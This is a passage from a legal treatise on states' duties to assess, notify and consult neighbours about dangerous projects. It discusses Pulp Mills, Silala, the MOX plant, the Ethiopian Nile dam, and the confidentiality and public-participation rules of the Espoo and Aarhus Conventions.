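Still, the critics are right about how the duty has worked so far. Costa Rica lost because it had done no assessment before construction. The Court did not find in either judgment that a state had done an assessment too poor to count. An affected state without a treaty like the Espoo Convention therefore has a much stronger complaint when a study is missing than when it is poor.

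### How assessments go wrong

A late assessment is the easiest failure to spot, because the neighbour only has to compare dates. Ukraine completed its assessment of the Bystroe Canal after work had begun, as Costa Rica did with its road. It is harder to prove that a government formally waited for the study but had already made its decision. Signs of this include construction contracts signed before the study was finished, and a report that covers ways to reduce the project's effects but not the option of refusing permission.

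A developer can also split a project into parts, each too small to seem dangerous. The utility might apply separately for the reactor, a cooling canal and a waste store, so that no study adds up their effects on the river. One way to detect this is to check whether each part would make sense without the others. The cooling canal, for example, would have no use without the reactor. Separate applications can also be made in good faith. ENCE and Botnia were different companies and submitted their plans nearly two years apart, but their mills would have shared the same stretch of water, and the lender commissioned a study of the cumulative impact. The rule that a major change needs a new authorisation gives some protection against splitting a project over time, because the new decision needs its own assessment.

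An otherwise careful study may leave out severe accidents. The utility may calculate the radiation from normal operation, add the minor accidents that the reactor's safety systems can handle, and conclude that the effects abroad will be negligible. A reader can recognize the omission because the study never describes what would happen if those systems failed. The omission matters because unlikely disasters are the main reason the ILC articles apply to a reactor, even though Uruguay's argument that states need not assess remote risks would seem to excuse it.

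An assessment can list alternatives without seriously considering them. The developer may dismiss every other site in a few lines, or compare the sites only on cost, sometimes after it has bought the land. Even a serious comparison can overlook the effects on the neighbouring state. Botnia considered four sites and had sensible grounds for its choice, but none of the reasons the Court recorded for rejecting the other three concerned harm to Argentina.

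## Notifying affected states and waiting for their reply

The duty to warn other states of a danger is older than modern environmental law. In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Three years later, in the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned of the minefield. The Court based this duty on "elementary considerations of humanity", a phrase the International Law Commission cites in support of article 8 of the ILC articles.

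### What the notification contains

The government sends the notification, even if a private company will build and run the plant. It normally uses diplomatic channels, or a third country if it has no diplomatic relations with the affected state.

The technical information sent with a notification under article 8 must include the State of origin's analysis as well as the raw data. The reactor's downstream neighbour should therefore get the utility's river measurements and accident calculations, not just a statement that an accident is improbable. The State of origin has to pass on only what was developed for the project, so it need not commission new research for its neighbour, but it must forward relevant data that become available later. It may withhold some material on grounds of secrecy.

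Sometimes a government makes an honest effort and still fails to identify every country at risk before it authorises the project. It must then notify any country it missed as soon as it learns of the risk and has had a reasonable time to work out who is affected.

An Espoo notification can contain much less than one under article 8 of the ILC articles. Article 3(2) of the convention requires information about the project (including any available information on its possible effects abroad), the nature of the decision that the government may take, and a reasonable deadline for replying. The State of origin must notify its neighbours no later than it informs its own public. A neighbour may therefore hear of a project before the assessment exists and can take part in preparing it, whereas under article 8 it receives a finished study to comment on.

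### When a notification is too late

A state that warns its neighbour early has little information to give, but if it waits until the information is complete, it may already have decided to go ahead. Argentina and Uruguay argued about this in *Pulp Mills*. Their 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, deals with the problem in two steps. A state planning works first informs the joint river commission, which has 30 days to judge whether they might cause significant damage to the other state. If the commission thinks they might, or cannot decide, the planning state sends a full notification to the other state through the commission. The commission cannot approve or reject a mill. *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Torres Bernárdez* limits its role in this procedure to carrying out the first review, extending the time for a reply and passing on messages.

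The International Court of Justice (2010) held that the duty to inform the commission applies at the latest when a company has asked for initial environmental authorisation, and before the government grants it. Uruguay had argued that it could not inform the commission early in planning, because there would be too little data to judge the project, and that it could wait until after the authorisation. The Court rejected this because the first step does not need a full impact assessment. The full notification, including the assessment, must come before the government decides whether the project is environmentally acceptable, so that the other state can point out what the assessment leaves out.

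Uruguay was late in notifying Argentina about both mills. The commission asked about the ENCE mill in October 2002 and April 2003, but received only a summary written for the public, which it considered inadequate. Uruguay authorised the mill on 9 October 2003 and notified Argentina on 27 October and 7 November. It authorised the Botnia mill on 14 February 2005 without having sent the commission any document about it, and Argentina received the file between August 2005 and January 2006.

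Uruguay pointed out that the companies had told the commission about their plans before the authorisations. The Court answered that the duty to notify belongs to the state, and that information from private sources does not fulfil it. Uruguay also relied on an understanding the two foreign ministers reached in March 2004. The Court held that the understanding could have replaced the treaty procedure only if Uruguay had complied with it, which it had not.

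### How long the State of origin must wait

The UN Watercourses Convention, a treaty on shared rivers and lakes, has a more detailed timetable than the ILC articles. The General Assembly adopted it in 1997 by 103 votes to 3, and it entered into force on 17 August 2014. The table compares the other three instruments with the Convention's articles 11 to 19, as they appear in the Centre for International Law's *1997 Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997).

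| | ILC articles | Watercourses Convention | Statute of the River Uruguay | Espoo Convention, article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | Up to 6 months | 6 months | 180 days from receipt of the full documents | A reasonable time, stated in the notification |
| Extension | None | 6 months, on request, if the evaluation is especially difficult | At the river commission's discretion, for complex plans | No rule |
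| What the State of origin may not do meanwhile | Take any decision on authorisation | Carry out the project or permit it without the notified state's consent | Authorise or build the works | No standstill in this article |
| Effect of silence | It may decide | It may proceed as notified | It may authorise or build | The notified state drops out of the procedure |
| Effect of an objection | Consultations on request, with no fixed standstill | Consultations, with a 6-month standstill on request | Up to 180 days of negotiation, without building | No rule |
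| Urgency exception | None | Immediate start to protect public health, safety or equally important interests | None in articles 7 to 12 | None |

The Espoo column is blank, but other articles of that convention require the State of origin to complete the assessment and take account of the consultations before it makes a final decision. However, article 3 lets the State of origin propose the deadline, so a neighbour may have to argue that three weeks, for example, is not a reasonable time to study a reactor. According to *Article 13*, a guide to that provision of the UN Watercourses Convention, the Commission considered a general standard of this kind when it drafted the convention but settled on six months.

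Article 8 of the ILC articles requires the State of origin to delay authorization only until the affected state responds. Read literally, this means that if the affected state objects after three weeks, the wait ends, and nothing in the articles expressly stops the State of origin from issuing the permit the next day. If it did so, it would have trouble showing that it then consulted in good faith. Even so, an affected state that relies on the ILC articles should ask in its reply for an agreed further pause.

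The Watercourses Convention gives the notified state something close to a veto, but only for the reply period. If the notified state does not reply in that period, the State of origin may go ahead, and a late reply cannot stop it. Failing to reply can also reduce the compensation the notified state later receives. Suppose it does not reply, the upstream state then spends $50 million on foundations, and the dam later damages farms downstream. If the downstream state claims compensation, the upstream state may deduct from the claim any of that spending it would have avoided had it received an objection in time.

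The urgency exception covers only measures of "the utmost urgency", such as repairing a dam that is about to fail. The state of origin must send a formal declaration of urgency with the relevant data, and must consult promptly if another state asks. A project whose only urgency is that the government wants electricity sooner would probably not meet this test.

### The timetable for a dam

Suppose two parties to the Watercourses Convention share a river, and the upstream state wants to build a dam. The downstream state uses all the time the convention allows.

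| Date | Step | May building start? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The upstream state sends the notification, with its impact assessment and data | No |
| August 2027 | The downstream state cannot yet model the effect of a drought on its irrigation, and asks for an extension | No |
| 1 September 2027 | The ordinary reply period ends | Only if the downstream state has neither replied nor asked for more time |
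| 1 March 2028 | The extended period ends. The downstream state objects, gives documented reasons and requests a standstill. Consultations open the same day | No |
| 1 September 2028 | The second standstill ends | Yes, even without an agreement |

The earliest lawful start is therefore eighteen months after the notification, or possibly slightly later, because the convention does not state clearly whether the last six months run from the objection or from the opening of talks. This assumes that the downstream state requests the second standstill when it sends its objection. If it does not, building may begin much earlier, in March 2028, while the two governments are still talking.

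An upstream state that follows the timetable must still use the river equitably and take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm. It could breach the convention if its dam takes too much water, even if construction began when the timetable allowed.

### Building after the talks fail

Uruguay authorised works for the Botnia mill before its talks with Argentina had ended. It approved the first phase of construction in April 2005. In May the two governments set up a technical group to carry out the negotiations that the 1975 Statute required, and in July Uruguay authorised a port terminal for the mill. According to the International Court of Justice's press release on its judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Uruguay had no right to authorise or build the works during the period of consultation and negotiation, and it breached its duty to negotiate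 by doing so.

The negotiations failed on 3 February 2006. Argentina argued that Uruguay then had to wait for the Court's judgment, which came more than four years later. The Court found no such duty in the Statute. The International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute* quotes the Court's conclusion that after the negotiation period a state may build "at its own risk". Raúl Vinuesa, the judge Argentina had chosen, dissented because he thought the Statute obliges states that still disagree to submit the dispute to the Court.

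The Court's reading prevents a neighbour from stopping a project for years simply by suing. It also means the mill may be running by the time the judges decide. The "risk" for Uruguay was small. The Court refused to order the mill's dismantling or compensation for the losses Argentina claimed in tourism and agriculture, because Uruguay had been free to build after February 2006 and had breached no substantive obligation.

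ENCE had abandoned its mill about ten months after starting work on it. The Botnia mill, which Argentina had wanted removed, went on producing pulp and now belongs to the Finnish company UPM. In July 2010, three months after the judgment, the two presidents agreed on joint monitoring of the mill and of other sources of waste on the river, and in August the governments created a scientific committee within the river commission, according to the International Water Law Project's *South American Regional Documents*.

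### What a state can do if nobody told it

A state that requests notification under article 11 of the ILC articles must document reasonable grounds, not just a vague fear, for believing that the activity may put it at risk of significant harm. The Commission describes this as asking for a "second look", because the state of origin may have assessed the project and concluded in good faith that it was harmless.

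If the State of origin still sees no duty to notify, it must reply within a reasonable time and document its own reasons. The other state can then insist on prompt consultations and, during them, ask the State of origin to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This protection is weak because the State of origin will usually be the first to judge what is appropriate. Article 18 of the Watercourses Convention is firmer, since it requires a six-month standstill if the other state asks for one when requesting consultations.

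That rule has a perverse result. A state that notifies properly may have to wait eighteen months, while one that does not notify, and then refuses a request to do so with reasons, has to wait only six. The refusal may breach the convention if the project was clearly risky, but after *Pulp Mills* a government might accept a declaration of breach in order to save a year.

A state that suspects a risk may also struggle to document its grounds. Satellite images can show that a dam is under construction, but not how its owner intends to operate it in a dry year.

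### When custom requires notification at all

The Silala rises in Bolivia's high wetlands and flows into Chile. Chile sued Bolivia in 2016, partly because, it said, Bolivia had not notified it of several plans near the river, including a fish farm, a weir and a mineral water bottling plant. Neither country had joined the Watercourses Convention, so Chile argued that article 12 of the convention reflected customary law. That article requires a state to notify others of measures that may have a "significant adverse effect" on them. The Commission had intended this as a lower threshold than significant harm.

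The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in December 2022, in *Dispute over the Status and Use of the Waters of the Silala*. It found that the Commission had cited no state practice or court decisions to show that article 12 was custom, and it declined to go beyond its earlier cases. Under customary law, a state on a shared river must notify and consult its neighbour about a planned activity that poses a risk of significant harm. Chile had neither alleged nor shown that Bolivia's plans posed such a risk. The Court still encouraged them to keep consulting each other.

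The ruling is sensible for a fish farm, since governments could hardly notify their neighbours of every small building near a river. But the affected state is supposed to receive the data so that it can judge the risk, yet it is entitled to the data only if there is a risk. The State of origin decides first whether there is one. If it wrongly finds none, its neighbour may lack the information to prove the mistake.

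In its 2015 judgment on Costa Rica's road, the Court said that a state must notify and consult if its impact assessment confirms a risk of significant harm. Costa Rica had made no assessment. The Court held that this was a breach and saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua. The failure to make an assessment, which left Nicaragua uninformed, thus also spared Costa Rica a ruling on the duty to notify.

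A lower threshold for notification, such as the one Chile proposed, would ease the problem because the decision about whom to notify would no longer depend on whether the project is dangerous. The Espoo Implementation Committee's view that states must notify unless they can exclude a significant impact has a similar effect. Outside treaties like the Espoo Convention, an affected state has to rely on the duty to screen.

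### The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

States on the Blue Nile disagree about whether any timetable applies. Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in 2011 and inaugurated it in September 2025. Its reservoir can hold about 74 billion cubic metres, according to allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights*. The Rio Times' *Egypt and Sudan Press Ethiopia on Nile Dam* (2026) reports that a 1959 agreement between Egypt and Sudan allots 55.5 billion cubic metres a year to Egypt and 18.5 billion to Sudan, which together are about equal to the reservoir's capacity.

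Ethiopia was not a party to the 1959 agreement and denies that two downstream states could settle its rights without it. This argument is strong because a treaty does not bind states that are not party to it. The Watercourses Convention does not help Egypt either, since Egypt and Ethiopia both abstained when the General Assembly adopted it and neither has joined. Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan signed a declaration of principles in 2015, committing them to cooperation, equitable use and the avoidance of significant harm. But they never agreed on final rules for filling and running the dam, and Ethiopia filled the reservoir in stages between 2020 and 2023, as ZNetwork's *Davos* recounts. Egypt and Sudan appealed to the UN Security Council.

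That leaves custom. Ethiopia maintains that the dam generates electricity without consuming water and does not harm the countries downstream. If so, it probably had no duty to notify them under Silala. But according to Egypt's president, the Nile supplies more than 98% of his country's renewable water, and a reservoir of this size can hold back a great deal of water while it fills. A careful government would very likely have found a risk of significant harm in 2011. Custom therefore probably required Ethiopia to notify and consult, but it is much less likely to have required any particular waiting period.

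In a joint declaration on 2 November 2026, Egypt and Sudan called on Ethiopia to respect prior notification, consultation and "consensus". ABC Color's *Egipto y Sudán rechazan las medidas unilaterales de Etiopía sobre el Nilo* (2026) reports that they would support projects on the southern Nile only if the affected states agreed. Neither the ILC articles nor the Watercourses Convention gives downstream states a right to require such agreement. Even if the convention had applied and Ethiopia had notified both states on the day work began, the last standstill period would have expired by mid-2013, more than twelve years before the inauguration.

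The dam is in operation, and the dispute is now about how Ethiopia runs it. Africanews' *Egypt and Sudan welcome US offer to resume mediation over Ethiopia's Nile* (2026) lists the open questions as how Ethiopia replenishes the reservoir, how much water it releases in a drought and how the three states settle future disputes. Egypt and Sudan want a binding agreement on these, while Ethiopia will accept only guidelines. In January 2026 President Trump offered to restart the American mediation that had collapsed in 2020, and Egypt and Sudan welcomed the offer. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers*, Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, was still calling for prior notification and the exchange of studies that October, and warned that Egypt would not accept a fait accompli. By early November the three governments still had no binding agreement.

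## What a state may keep secret

A state of origin has to send its neighbours the data behind its assessment, but some of that data could help a competitor copy the plant or a saboteur attack it. The main instruments therefore let the state withhold some information.

### The exceptions compared

Three of the texts in the table set rules for what governments tell each other. The fourth, the Aarhus Convention, is a 1998 UNECE treaty that gives members of the public rights to obtain environmental information and to take part in decisions.

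| | What the state may withhold | What it must still do | Who can review a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILC articles, article 14 | Information vital to national security or industrial secrets, or concerning intellectual property | Cooperate in good faith and give as much information as possible | A fact-finding commission, whose report does not bind |
| Watercourses Convention, article 31 | Information vital to national defence or security | The same | A fact-finding commission, or a court if both states accept one |
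| Espoo Convention, article 2(8) | Information that national law protects because supplying it would harm commercial secrecy or national security | Nothing further in this paragraph | The Implementation Committee, or a court or arbitrators if both states accept them |
| Aarhus Convention, article 4 | Information whose release would harm a listed interest, such as defence, public security or commercial confidentiality | Weigh the public interest, release the rest and give reasons | A court or other independent body in the state that refused |

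The International Law Commission meant article 14 as a narrow exception to the duties to inform other states and the public. The State of origin must still assess the risk and consult. Even when it has a good reason for secrecy, the Commission expects it to describe in general terms the risk and the type and extent of harm that its neighbour may face. The reactor's government could therefore withhold the guards' schedule and the fuel design, but not the fact that a severe accident could contaminate the neighbour's drinking water.

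Article 14 is worded more loosely than the Commission intended. A state may withhold security information and industrial secrets only if they are "vital", but it may withhold any information concerning intellectual property. That could include most of what a reactor vendor or a developer of AI models would prefer not to share. The Watercourses Convention has no commercial exception, so a government building a dam cannot refuse to share data merely because a contractor regards them as a trade secret.

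Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention gives the State of origin more discretion, because it preserves that state's existing secrecy laws and does not expressly require the state to provide as much information as possible. The assessment must still contain the information Appendix II requires, however, and a neighbour that received one with most of that information blacked out could complain to the Implementation Committee.

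Under the Aarhus Convention, an authority must interpret the grounds for refusing to disclose information narrowly, considering the public interest in disclosure and whether the information relates to emissions into the environment. Commercial confidentiality does not cover information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. For example, a utility may be able to withhold the price it pays for uranium, but not the amount of radioactive material it releases into a river.

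### Who decides

The State of origin always makes the first decision about whether to keep its own information secret. Under the ILC articles, a neighbour that disagrees can eventually insist on the fact-finding commission of article 19. Each side nominates one member, and those two choose a chair who is a national of neither state. But article 19 does not oblige a government to show the commission the document it is withholding. The Watercourses Convention requires states to give its fact-finding commission the information it needs, but article 31 overrides the rest of the convention, so a state may still withhold defence secrets.

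Review is strongest under the Aarhus Convention, because the reviewing body's final decision binds the authority that refused to disclose the information. Foreigners can also use the procedure, but they must bring their case in the country that is keeping the secret, where judges may be reluctant to question their own government on national security.

### The MOX plant

In 1993 British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), wholly owned by the British government, applied to build a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. The plant would make mixed oxide (MOX) reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. BNFL finished building it in 1996, but under European law Britain could let it operate only if its economic and other benefits outweighed the harm from radiation. The Environment Agency hired PA, a consultancy, to examine the business case and published PA's report in December 1997 without the commercially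 sensitive figures. In July 2001 ministers published a report by another consultancy, Arthur D. Little, also with cuts.

Ireland, whose nearest point is 184 kilometres from the plant, wanted both reports in full. The United Nations' *Proceedings pursuant to the OSPAR Convention (Ireland – United Kingdom)* (2003), which contains the later arbitral award, lists fourteen categories of missing information. They included the plant's capacity and working life, its expected sales and prices, the number of employees, the share of plutonium already on the site, and the likely number of shipments of plutonium and fuel. Most of this does not look environmental, but Ireland argued that Britain was using the plant's economic benefits to justify radioactive discharges into a shared sea, and that nobody could check the justification without the figures.

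Britain approved production at the MOX plant on 3 October 2001. Ireland had already begun an arbitration about the reports. Later that month it began a second, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, complaining that Britain had failed to assess the plant properly and had refused to share information. Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to suspend the plant's authorisation and stop the related shipments until the arbitrators in the second case were in place (ITLOS, *The MOX Plant Case*, 2001).

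ITLOS refused on 3 December 2001 because it found that the situation was not urgent enough in the short time before the arbitrators took over (quoted in *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson*, Anderson 2001). Instead, it ordered both governments to begin consultations "forthwith", exchange further information about the plant's possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and, as appropriate, devise measures to prevent pollution (ITLOS 2001).

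Ireland had not asked for this order, but the order suited a dispute about facts. Several judges, including Akl and Marsit, observed in a joint declaration that the two governments agreed on almost none of the scientific evidence. They thought the tribunal might have been expected to preserve the existing situation, as it had in an earlier case about tuna fishing, but they supported its decision. The order did not settle which information Britain could keep secret.

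That question was for the tribunal in the arbitration Ireland had brought over the reports under the OSPAR Convention, a 1992 treaty protecting the north-east Atlantic. Article 9 requires authorities to provide available information on the condition of the sea, and on activities likely to affect it adversely, to anyone who asks. They may refuse on several grounds, including commercial confidentiality. Britain argued that it only had to maintain a national system for handling requests. A majority of the three arbitrators held that a state must actually provide the information. An international tribunal can therefore decide whether a state has wrongly withheld it.

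Ireland still lost. On 2 July 2003 a majority of the tribunal, its chairman Michael Reisman and Britain's appointee Lord Mustill, held that none of the fourteen categories was "information" within the meaning of article 9. In their view, sales forecasts and staff numbers did not describe the state of the sea, and Ireland had not shown that they concerned anything likely to harm it. The majority thought Ireland's argument would make article 9 cover anything that had helped the plant to open, however remotely. Because the claim failed on this ground, the tribunal never decided whether commercial confidentiality justified the cuts.

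Gavan Griffith, Ireland's appointee, dissented. He reasoned that because Britain had weighed the plant's economic benefits against its environmental harm, information about the benefits was as relevant as information about the harm. He noted that the Aarhus Convention's definition of environmental information includes cost-benefit analyses used in environmental decisions. The majority refused to apply that definition because the treaty was not yet in force for either country. Griffith would have held another hearing on confidentiality before ordering any disclosure.

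The majority's reading suits a treaty about the sea, but it treats the fourteen categories too much alike. Ireland would learn little about the Irish Sea from the price of MOX fuel, but rather more from the number of plutonium shipments to a plant on that sea's coast. The award also gives governments less support for secrecy than the result suggests, because the tribunal decided only what "information" meant in one treaty. Article 8 of the ILC articles, for example, is not limited to information about the state of the environment.

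The Law of the Sea arbitration produced no ruling on the merits. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case* (2003) explains that the arbitrators suspended it in June 2003 because the dispute might belong exclusively to the European Court of Justice. In 2006 that court held that Ireland had breached European Community law by taking the case elsewhere. Britain announced the plant's closure in 2011. The plant had produced far less fuel than planned, and the business case, which Ireland had never been able to read in full, had proved wrong.

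### Informing without disclosing everything

Britain usually relied on redaction, and in some respects did it well. PA set written criteria for its cuts. It removed figures if publishing them would help competitors win customers or enter the market, reveal the economics of BNFL's process, or breach contracts. It also removed details about plutonium that could endanger security. It replaced each removed passage with a box describing the kind of information and the reason for the cut.

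They could not know whether the cuts were necessary. PA consulted BNFL before recommending them, and the Environment Agency made the final choice. When BNFL objected to the cuts that Arthur D. Little proposed in 2001, ministers decided what to publish, although their government owned the company. In 1999 ministers had restored some of the material cut from PA's report, which suggests that the original cuts went too far. A neighbouring state that has seen this happen has reason to doubt later redacted reports too.

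A state could also share the results but withhold the methods. The reactor's government could send a map of the area that would need evacuation after a severe accident, without explaining which valves would have to fail. This is close to the minimum that the Commission expects under article 14, and enough for the neighbour to plan shelters and stock iodine tablets. But the neighbour has to take the map on trust, because its scientists cannot test the assumptions behind it. Such trust was scarce at Sellafield, where BNFL discovered in 1999 that someone had falsified measurements of fuel pellets at its MOX demonstration facility.

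The two governments could instead let an agreed person read the full document in confidence. The OSPAR tribunal did something similar for its October 2002 hearing. It received the uncut reports and let Ireland's independent counsel read them once they had signed confidentiality undertakings. Counsel could read the reports only at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, could not copy them, and had to hand in any notes for destruction when the hearing ended.

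These precautions protected BNFL's secrets but put Ireland at some disadvantage. Ireland's lawyers could see the sales forecasts, but the tribunal declined at that stage to show them to Gordon MacKerron, the expert witness who could have said whether they were realistic. Confidential review works best when the reviewer has the right technical knowledge. Even then, the affected state receives a conclusion it cannot check, from someone who may not be free to explain it. The State of origin must also trust the reviewer not to disclose the information.

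A permanent international body can do the same job. Under article 37 of the treaty that created Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, a member state must send the European Commission general data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste. The Commission consults experts and gives an opinion on whether the plan could contaminate another member state. Britain submitted its data on the MOX plant in August 1996, and in February 1997 the Commission concluded that the plant was not liable to contaminate other countries enough to matter for health.

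The opinion did not persuade Ireland, which formally opposed the plant less than six weeks later. It covered only accidents "of the type and magnitude considered in the general data", which Britain had supplied. An outside body can check a government's calculations for the accidents the government presents, but it also needs the power to ask about others.

A government can also give its neighbour the sensitive material directly, on condition that the neighbour keeps it secret. Ireland offered to accept such terms in June 2003, when it asked the Law of the Sea arbitrators for monthly discharge figures, safety reports and the arrival times of ships carrying radioactive material. The neighbour's own experts can then check the material, but its government can tell its citizens only whether it is satisfied. The International Law Commission accepts that confidentiality may limit how far the public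 can take part in an assessment.

### Are the worst dangers the easiest to hide?

These exceptions seem to protect the wrong activities, because a state could learn the least about its neighbours' most dangerous projects. A plant that handles plutonium has many more secrets that a neighbouring state would want to know than a tannery does, and the host government can invoke both national security and commercial secrecy to keep them.

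In its 2003 list, Ireland asked for the results of any reappraisal since 11 September 2001 of the risks to the MOX plant and to associated facilities such as Sellafield's waste tanks, and for details of the measures taken in response. This information would have been among the most useful to Ireland in judging the worst that could happen at the site, but also among the most useful to someone planning an attack.

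The standard reply is that states would not take part without an exception, because no government will join a treaty that obliges it to hand over military secrets. Drafters have evidently believed this, since the International Law Commission found that treaties on exchanging information commonly include such clauses. There is less evidence that states would refuse to join without an exception for commercial secrets. The Watercourses Convention does not protect commercial secrets and took seventeen years to enter into force, but disputes over water between upstream and downstream states probably explain the delay better.

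The need for participation may justify an exception, but that does not mean the State of origin alone should decide when to use it. Security also does not usually require a state to hide the size of a danger. Britain could have told Ireland how far radiation from a burst waste tank would spread without revealing how to cause such a burst. Sharing estimates like this can answer most of the objection when the neighbour already knows that the plant exists, especially if an outside expert confirms the figures.

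What a state must disclose is much harder to determine when the facility itself is secret. A state that stores explosives in an undeclared depot near its border cannot describe the risk to its neighbour without revealing the depot. Under Article 14, the neighbour is then protected only by the state's duty to cooperate in good faith, and it cannot ask anyone to review the decision to hide a depot it has never heard of.

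## Hearing the public of another country

The duties described so far are ones that governments owe each other. But an accident would harm people, who would have to leave their homes or stop drinking from the river. Several instruments give these people a right to information and a chance to comment. General international law has few rules on this, but some regional treaties cover it extensively.

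### Whom the rules protect

Article 13 of the International Law Commission's articles requires the states concerned to give the public likely to be affected relevant information about the activity, its risk and the harm that might result, and then to "ascertain their views". The Commission thought that informing people would be pointless without also ascertaining their views. The duty covers people on both sides of the border, including interest groups and independent experts. The state of origin has already sent most of the information to the affected state, so passing it on should cost little apart from translation.

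Each government may choose how to inform the public, for example through the media, local authorities or non-governmental organisations. If the State of origin cannot easily reach people abroad, it may go through their government. The Commission also expects that government to inform its public before it replies to the notification. The reactor's downstream neighbour should therefore not withhold the file from its citizens for six months and then answer on their behalf.

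It is doubtful whether article 13 binds a state that has joined no treaty on the subject. The Commission attributed the article to "new trends" in the law, and in *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice found that the article imposed no duty to consult.

The Espoo Convention is firmer, requiring in article 2(6) that the State of origin give the public in the affected areas an opportunity to participate equivalent to that of its own public. If people living near a reactor get the full study, eight weeks to read it and a hearing, the government cannot give people across the border only a press release and one week to respond. States can still disagree about what counts as equivalent, for example whether joining a hearing by video link is equivalent to attending in person.

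The Aarhus Convention combines equal treatment with a minimum standard. Article 3(9) forbids discrimination by citizenship, nationality or domicile. Article 6 requires early notice, access to the documents, reasonable time and a chance to comment while all options are still open. Without this minimum, a state that ignored its own people could ignore foreigners too. In 2020, Spain extended the life of the Almaraz nuclear plant, less than 100 kilometres from Portugal, without public participation in either country. When a Portuguese political party complained, the Convention's Compliance Committee considered the case under article 6 and the definition of the public concerned, not under article 3(9), according to *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026).

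In Latin America and the Caribbean, the Escazú Agreement of 2018 gives rights to information, participation and justice similar to those in the Aarhus Convention, and also protects environmental campaigners. However, it defines each party's public as its nationals and people subject to its jurisdiction. Uruguay's public would not normally include an Argentine living across the river from a Uruguayan pulp mill, so the agreement is much less useful than the Aarhus Convention to people affected by a project in a neighbouring country.

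### Running a consultation across a border

The state of origin makes the decision and must give the affected public the opportunity to participate, but officials in the affected state know which newspapers people read and can easily book a hall. The Espoo Convention therefore makes both states responsible for informing the affected public and enabling it to comment. European Union law does the same. A provision quoted in the English Court of Appeal's *R (An Taisce) v SSECC* (2014) requires both governments, "each insofar as it is concerned", to make the information available in the affected country. Neither rule requires a hearing there. Each government may assume the other has done the work, so the two should agree in writing who publishes what, and when.

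The same agreement should cover translation, because the Espoo Convention does not say who translates or who pays. The Compliance Committee has held that the ban on discrimination does not oblige a state to translate documents into any language a foreigner requests. But an authority that already has a translation must provide it.

Lithuania tested this rule when it complained about the nuclear plant that Belarus was building at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. It objected, among other things, that the Lithuanian translation of the impact assessment was poor. Schneider and Andrusevych report that the Committee regretted that the two governments had not agreed in advance on translating at least the main documents, but found no discrimination on this point. The full report was available in Russian and English. According to the 2011 census, 63% of Lithuanians spoke Russian and 30%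 spoke English, so between 7% and 37% spoke neither, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. That left many people with a poor translation, and a state that relied on the ruling would be doing the minimum. It would be fairer for the developer to pay for a proper translation of the summary and of every chapter on effects abroad.

People also need access to the documents. In an earlier case about the Ostrovets plant, the Committee found it insufficient that people could read the documentation only at the plant directorate's premises in Minsk, without making copies. Someone who lives in another town and asks for copies must be able to get the whole file near home or in electronic form, and for a foreigner the electronic version is usually the only practical one.

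The Aarhus Convention requires "reasonable" time frames but does not specify their length. EU law sets a minimum of 30 days for the public to comment on an assessment report, and the Committee found ten working days too short in a case about a Lithuanian landfill. People abroad often need longer than people at home, because translation and other tasks take up part of the period. Suppose the State of origin allows the affected State six weeks to reply. If translation takes three weeks and officials need one to compile the comments, citizens have two weeks to read the report and respond.

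The authority must take due account of the comments it receives and publish its decision with reasons, but it does not have to follow the comments. Suppose 20,000 people across the border write to oppose the reactor, and one engineer writes that the flood model omits a tributary. The regulator may reject all of these comments, but the engineer's is harder to dismiss because a reasoned decision has to explain why the tributary does not matter. Article 13 of the ILC articles is weaker, since it requires states to ascertain the public's views but does not expressly require them to respond.

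Participation also depends on people being safe when they speak. The Aarhus Convention forbids states to penalise, persecute or harass anyone for using their rights under it. The Committee found that Belarus broke this rule when police detained a campaigner at a 2013 street action for a documents check that lasted almost as long as the action itself. This also matters abroad, because people in a neighbouring country often learn about a plant from campaigners who live near it.

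### Which court a foreigner can use

Someone who believes a foreign government has licensed a dangerous plant unlawfully will usually have to sue in that government's own courts. Article 15 of the ILC articles forbids the State of origin to discriminate by nationality, residence or the place where the injury might occur when it grants access to its procedures. A court cannot turn away a fishing cooperative just because the fish would die on the other side of the border. The Commission took the rule from article 32 of the UN Watercourses Convention. *Article 32*, the UN Watercourses Convention guide to that provision, describes it as protecting both foreigners living in the State of origin and people across the border.

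Article 15 requires only equal access, so it does not help foreigners challenge a permit if local residents cannot. The International Law Commission also did not regard it as discrimination that some courts require non-residents to post a bond for costs. A bond of €50,000 would be enough to stop most village associations from suing. The Aarhus Convention goes further by requiring that court review of permit decisions not be prohibitively expensive.

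A 1974 convention between Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had gone further. It allows anyone affected by a harmful activity in one of the other countries to ask that country's courts or authorities to decide whether the activity is permissible, and to appeal on the same terms as a local party. For example, a Dane can contest a Swedish factory before it causes any damage.

### Two complaints from Germany

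Unlike the Espoo Convention at the time of the Bystroe dispute, the Aarhus Convention lets members of the public of any nationality complain to its Compliance Committee. The Committee decides whether a state has complied, but it cannot cancel a permit. It sends its findings to the Meeting of the Parties for endorsement. Schneider and Andrusevych regard endorsed findings as binding on all parties, but endorsement can take time. Before the parties' eighth meeting, a paper from the Council of the EU proposed postponing decisions on some findings because the deadline left too little time to prepare.

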